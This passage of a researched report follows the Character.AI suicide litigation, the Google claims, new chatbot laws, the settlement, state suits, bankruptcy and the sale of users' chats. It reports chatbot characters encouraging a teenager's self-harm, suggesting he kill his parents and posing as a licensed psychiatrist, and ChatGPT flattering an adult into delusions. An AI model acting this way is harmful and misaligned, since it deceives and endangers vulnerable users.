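The critics thought even this was a mistake. Goldman replied that "words strung together" are the definition of speech, and that the real uncertainty is about who is speaking. He also noted that Barrett's opinion was not binding law. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls Conway's analysis "cursory". FIRE filed a brief supporting Character.AI's request for permission to appeal immediately, arguing that AI is a tool for expression like any other. It also warned that early rulings on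 new technology can become defaults for decades, as an early case on Section 230 did. The criticism of Conway's reasoning is largely persuasive, because it would be strange if a law banning chatbots from criticising the government raised no First Amendment issue. FIRE's comparison with other tools is less persuasive, because a novelist who uses a word processor chooses the words, whereas nobody at Character.AI chose what the Daenerys character wrote to Setzer.

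Jain and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, argued the opposite on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast. Jain called the argument about listeners "a back door" that "leads to complete immunity". Lessig had argued in a 2021 essay that the First Amendment does not cover "replicants", his word for machines that generate language without human deliberation. Their best point is that a company should not escape responsibility for words by saying nobody chose them. But Jain exaggerated the danger, since defamation and threats are unprotected even when people want to hear them. Both also worried that machines might eventually gain legal personhood, though nobody had asked for that in this case, and Conway noted in passing that a chatbot is not a person with constitutional rights.

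### The case against Google

Google's connection with Character.AI began before the company existed. The complaint alleges that Shazeer and De Freitas wanted to release LaMDA in 2021, that Google refused on safety and fairness grounds, and that they started work on Character.AI while still employed at Google. In May 2023, Google began supplying Character.AI with cloud computing and received a note convertible into shares. In August 2024, a $2.7 billion deal took the founders back to Google. Google got a non-exclusive licence and Character.AI continued as a separate company, although The Dispatch calls the deal an acquisition.

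The 2024 deal came five months after Setzer died, so it cannot have contributed to his death. Garcia's lawyers used it as evidence of a plan in which a start-up would take risks with the technology that Google would not, and Google would then take back the engineers. In a sworn declaration of August 2025, Shazeer said he did not consider returning to Google until about November 2023, and that he also talked to Meta, OpenAI and xAI. If that is true, it is unlikely that his return was planned from the beginning.

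Garcia's first theory treated Google as a component-part manufacturer, a company that supplies part of a finished product. Such a company can be liable if the part is defective, or if the company substantially participated in integrating it into a defective design. Conway said that Google would not be a supplier merely because Character.AI used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But the claim could continue because Garcia had alleged that the underlying model was built at Google, and that Character.AI could not have existed without Google's specialised chips and cloud services.

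Shazeer's declaration contradicts much of this. He said the new model drew on his published research but contained no Google code, data or trade secrets. Microsoft and Oracle had supplied most of the computing power until March 2023, and Google competed with another provider to win the later contract. He was a defendant and by then a Google employee again, so a court would have reason to test his account. If his account is accurate, the theory is much weaker, because computing power has little to do with why a character seems human.

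Garcia's lawyer Matt Bergman called the component-part ruling "historic" in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Under the rule, a supplier of a sound component is liable only if it substantially helped integrate the component into the product. That is narrower than Goldman feared, which was that any company supplying a language model could be strictly liable for whatever others build with it. The rule would still give model suppliers a reason to be careful about how closely they work with customers.

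The second theory was aiding and abetting. Garcia had to show that Character.AI committed a wrong, that Google actually knew about it, and that Google gave substantial help. Carelessness about warning signs would not be enough. Conway inferred from Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA that Google may have known. Garcia's side later added a declaration from Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team and co-wrote a 2020 paper warning that systems built to mimic humans "bring risk of extreme harms". This evidence shows that people at Google understood the general danger, but not that Google knew what Character.AI was doing with teenagers in 2023, which is the main weakness of the claim.

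On whether Google gave substantial help, Conway distinguished the case from a 2023 Supreme Court decision, which held that Twitter had not aided terrorists by letting them use its platform like everyone else. Google's cloud services, by contrast, were available only to sophisticated customers and were allegedly tailored to Character.AI. Still, a big cloud contract may be ordinary business. The plaintiffs added detail to the aiding-and-abetting claim that summer, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025).

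Google also faced the unjust enrichment claim. Conway said that acquiring models trained on users' chats was too indirect a benefit, but that access to Setzer's own data could count if Garcia proved it. Garcia dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the suit. In a response much like its statement to Swisher's programme, Google told Law360 that it strongly disagreed with the order and denied any part in making or running the app or its components.

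### Shazeer and De Freitas

Garcia also sued the two founders personally, but she first had to establish that a Florida court had power over them. She conceded that the ordinary rules did not give it that power, so her lawyers argued that the company was the founders' "alter ego". They had to show that the founders dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it for an improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the harm. Conway found the allegations sufficient to allow 90 days of evidence-gathering, after which the founders could again ask for the claims to be dismissed.

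Shazeer did so in August 2025. The filings attached to Garcia's testimony describe a company that had raised nearly $200 million and had a board, outside accountants, its own offices and about 150 employees by the time he left. He also swore that he became a minority shareholder in March 2023, a month before Setzer downloaded the app. The plaintiffs answered that he had been chief executive, sole director and majority shareholder, and that his control was "absolute". Both could be true at different times, but Shazeer's account covers the period that matters. On the third requirement, the plaintiffs mostly argued that the chatbot had caused the death, but they still needed to connect the death to misuse of the corporate structure.

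The plaintiffs argued in the alternative that Shazeer had personally directed the release of a dangerous product, so the company could not shield him. They quoted him saying on a podcast, "let's just build this thing and launch as fast as we can". The remark is better evidence of haste than of a sham company, and it supports a case about his own conduct. But he launched the app nationwide, and the plaintiffs had little evidence that he had aimed it at Florida in particular. Even if he had won on this point, the court would only have decided that Florida was the wrong place to sue him.

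## What happened to the suit, the company and the rules for minors?

On 9 December 2024, four days after the Swisher episode came out, two more families sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in a federal court in Texas. They had the same lawyers as Garcia. Their children, aged 17 and 11, were both alive, so the case concerned injuries rather than a death. The families asked the court to take the app offline until the defendants could show they had fixed its defects. They also accused the company of breaking the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that requires parental consent before a service collects personal data from children under 13.

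The older boy's mother, known in court as A.F., later described what happened to him in *Testimony of A.F.* (2025). Her son, who has autism, downloaded the app in 2023. Within months, she said, he was having daily panic attacks, had lost 20 pounds and had begun to harm himself. She found chats on his phone in which characters encouraged the self-harm and turned him against his parents and their church. In one exchange reproduced in the complaint, a character treated killing his parents as a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

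A.F. also said the company argued that her son, at 15, had accepted terms that required disputes to go to private arbitration and capped its liability at $100. She said it then refused to take part in the arbitration she started. Other families sued in Colorado and New York.

### The chatbots of Setzer

On 19 March 2025, more than a year after her son's death, Garcia discovered a chatbot of him on Character.AI. Her lawyers searched the app and found several more with his name and picture, according to *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide* (Nolan, 2025). Some of their opening lines joked about his "AI girlfriend". One offered calls in an imitation of his voice, which Jain described to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism as "eerily similar". She asked it how it felt about his family missing him. It replied that it missed them too, but could help more people "in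 this consciousness".

Character.AI removed the chatbots for breaking its terms of service. It said users made hundreds of thousands of characters a day and it kept adding to a blocklist meant to stop such characters. The volume is a fair excuse for missing an obscure name, but Setzer's had been in the news since October 2024, so the company had about five months to add it to the list. Also in October 2024, the BBC had found characters on the app based on two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

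### The Senate hearing and the laws of October 2025

Garcia and A.F. testified on 16 September 2025 before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. A.F., who had stayed anonymous until then, asked Congress to require safety testing and independent certification before companies release AI tools, and to protect families' right to sue in open court. She also said the company had recently made her son give evidence while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of the people treating him.

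California acted first, with Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal messages, which includes referring users to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

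The crisis procedure addresses the clearest gap in Setzer's case, the missing hotline pop-up. The rule on sexual content covers only explicit images and statements telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct, so much written role-play may fall outside it. The law also doesn't require operators to check anyone's age.

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a stricter federal bill, the GUARD Act, on 28 October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify ages with more than a self-reported birth date. Chatbots would have to disclose that they are not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that, and could not claim to be licensed professionals. Companies could be fined up to $100,000 for chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. In November 2026, state attorneys general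 relied on state consumer protection and chatbot laws when they listed the safeguards they wanted from a buyer of Character.AI.

### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

The day after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower that limit. This went well beyond the separate teenage model it had promised in December 2024. In *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, Giella quotes the company calling its steps "more conservative than our peers".

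Teenagers kept their accounts and could still make videos and other things with characters. They could also use Stories, interactive fiction in which the user makes choices. The change removed the kind of long private conversation in which Setzer became attached to Daenerys, but it kept the characters.

The company combined its own age-estimation model with outside verification tools to identify users under 18. The system sorted users into age brackets, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). Lawyers for the families worried about how well the company would carry out the change, and about how a sudden cutoff would affect teenagers who had come to depend on a chatbot.

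State attorneys general later raised a similar doubt about enforcement. In a notice summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they pointed out that the ban covered only users the company correctly identified as minors, and that users could get around it. They also objected that the ban was voluntary, so the company or a future owner could reverse it at any time.

### The settlement

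A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, Shazeer, De Freitas and Google. Duffy reported for CNN, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, that the defendants had also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. Garcia's lawyer Matthew Bergman represented the plaintiffs in all five cases.

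This was a settlement in principle, so the parties still had to write and sign the final terms. They disclosed no terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability. The Associated Press (2026) noted that judges still had to approve the agreements. The court dismissed Garcia's suit at once but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or, for good cause, reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

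The parties seem to have finalised the settlement, although either the deal or its paperwork took longer than 90 days. In July 2026 a company spokesperson told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the company had reached "a comprehensive settlement of all claims" in the families' lawsuits over alleged injuries to minors. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) cites a court document to report that Garcia's case was "settled and dismissed" in October 2026. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) puts the settlement in 2025, but the filings date from January 2026.

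Because the terms are secret, nobody outside the case knows what the families received or whether the company promised them changes to the app. The settlement ended Garcia's case, so Judge Conway's May 2025 order remains its main legal ruling.

### The states sue

A private settlement does not stop a state from suing, and Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, did so the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls his case the first state suit over harm from a chatbot. He sued the company and its two founders, but not Google, in a Kentucky state court. He accuses the company of telling parents and children that the service was safe without disclosing that characters might insist they were real. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, the state wants a permanent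 injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits.

Pennsylvania followed on 1 May 2026 with a much narrower case, brought by Governor Josh Shapiro's administration rather than the attorney general. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, a character claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a fake licence number. The state asked a court to stop the company's chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. This should be easier to prove than Garcia's case, because the state can point to the false claim and doesn't have to show that it caused a death.

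Texas investigated the company twice but had not sued it by October 2026. The first investigation began within days of the Texas families' lawsuit and also covered 14 other technology companies. The second concerned the marketing of chatbots as mental health resources (Mealey's, *Texas Opens Investigation Into Character.AI, Meta Over Chatbot Marketing*, 2025).

### Bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts and any sale. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that the chief executive, by then Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

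The lawsuits probably hastened the collapse, but the company's finances were bad enough without them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites figures 404 Media took from a declaration by Adams. The company never earned more than $5.3 million in a month from all sources. In the first eight months of 2026, it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month excluding legal bills. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

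The same figures cast some doubt on Garcia's complaint, which put the cost of running the service at about $30 million a month. Adams gave the computing bill for 2024 as $13.8 million a month. The service's other costs would have had to exceed that bill for the total to reach $30 million.

Two days after the filing, 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court what they would want from any buyer, including age checks that don't rely on a birthday the user types in, restrictions on minors' open-ended chat, and the removal of characters posing as therapists or doctors. They said they had negotiated with the company over such terms before the bankruptcy without reaching agreement.

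### The sale of users' chats

The company's most valuable assets included its users' conversations. On 14 November it chose an opening bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been incorporated the day before. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. The deal covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, as well as IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

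The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected on 20 November. The agreement did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections, nor did it limit what the buyer could do with the data afterwards. The attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms, or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. A Justice Department official appointed a privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, to advise the court.

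The company also tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge let the bid go forward only if the company named the backer, which turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a much higher bid, which the company valued at over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration" in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay a further $20 million for a non-exclusive, permanent licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with some of its legal claims. The court still has to approve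 both deals and has set a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

The announcement also contained a concession on children's data. The app will keep running and adults' chats will move with it, but the buyer will receive "no accounts of under-18 users, or their associated data". This answers much of the states' objection, but perhaps less than it seems to, because the states had argued that weak age checks between 2022 and 2025 probably led the company to record many minors as adults. And someone who confided in a character at 15 in 2023 is now an adult, but the company did not say that it would hold back chats from before a user's eighteenth birthday. Nor did it say whether it would delete the data it keeps.

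The buyer also gets the AI models, which were trained partly on users' chats. Jones points out that deleting a chat does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it, and that nobody has established whether Setzer's own chats are still in the data. The attorneys general cited earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data. Jain had raised much the same remedy in November 2024.

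### What the families can still claim

Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company and turns what it owes into claims on whatever money is left. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI said it wanted to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows. The new owner would then generally not have to pay for harm that occurred under the old one. A family with an unsettled claim would have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, alongside other creditors.

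Those proceeds may not cover the company's debts. The two winning bids include about $44.7 million in cash, while Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. The proceeds also have to cover the costs of the bankruptcy. Garcia and the other families who settled are probably in a better position, since Google was a party to their agreement and is not bankrupt. It is not public whether Character.AI had paid its share before October.

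### Jain's later cases

Jain told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in July 2026 that about 80% of the roughly 250 people who have contacted her organisation are men. They describe lost sleep, dependency and withdrawal from other people, as Garcia did, but many also describe delusions. Some came to believe they were in a romantic relationship with the chatbot, were close to a scientific breakthrough or had been chosen as a messiah. Jain said that at the worst point, people were using chatbots for 10 to 16 hours a day.

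One of her clients is Jacob Irwin, a 31-year-old cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin. According to Jain, ChatGPT assured him that he had discovered a way to bend time, and when he doubted this, it told him he had surpassed Galileo, Turing and Einstein. Hospitals held him against his will several times. Jain says he is alive because his mother persisted in getting him care. OpenAI called such cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it had kept improving how ChatGPT recognises distress and directs people to real-world support.

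Irwin was an adult using a general-purpose assistant, so a ban on companion chatbots for minors would not have protected him. More recently, Jain has also received complaints about several smaller chatbot platforms.
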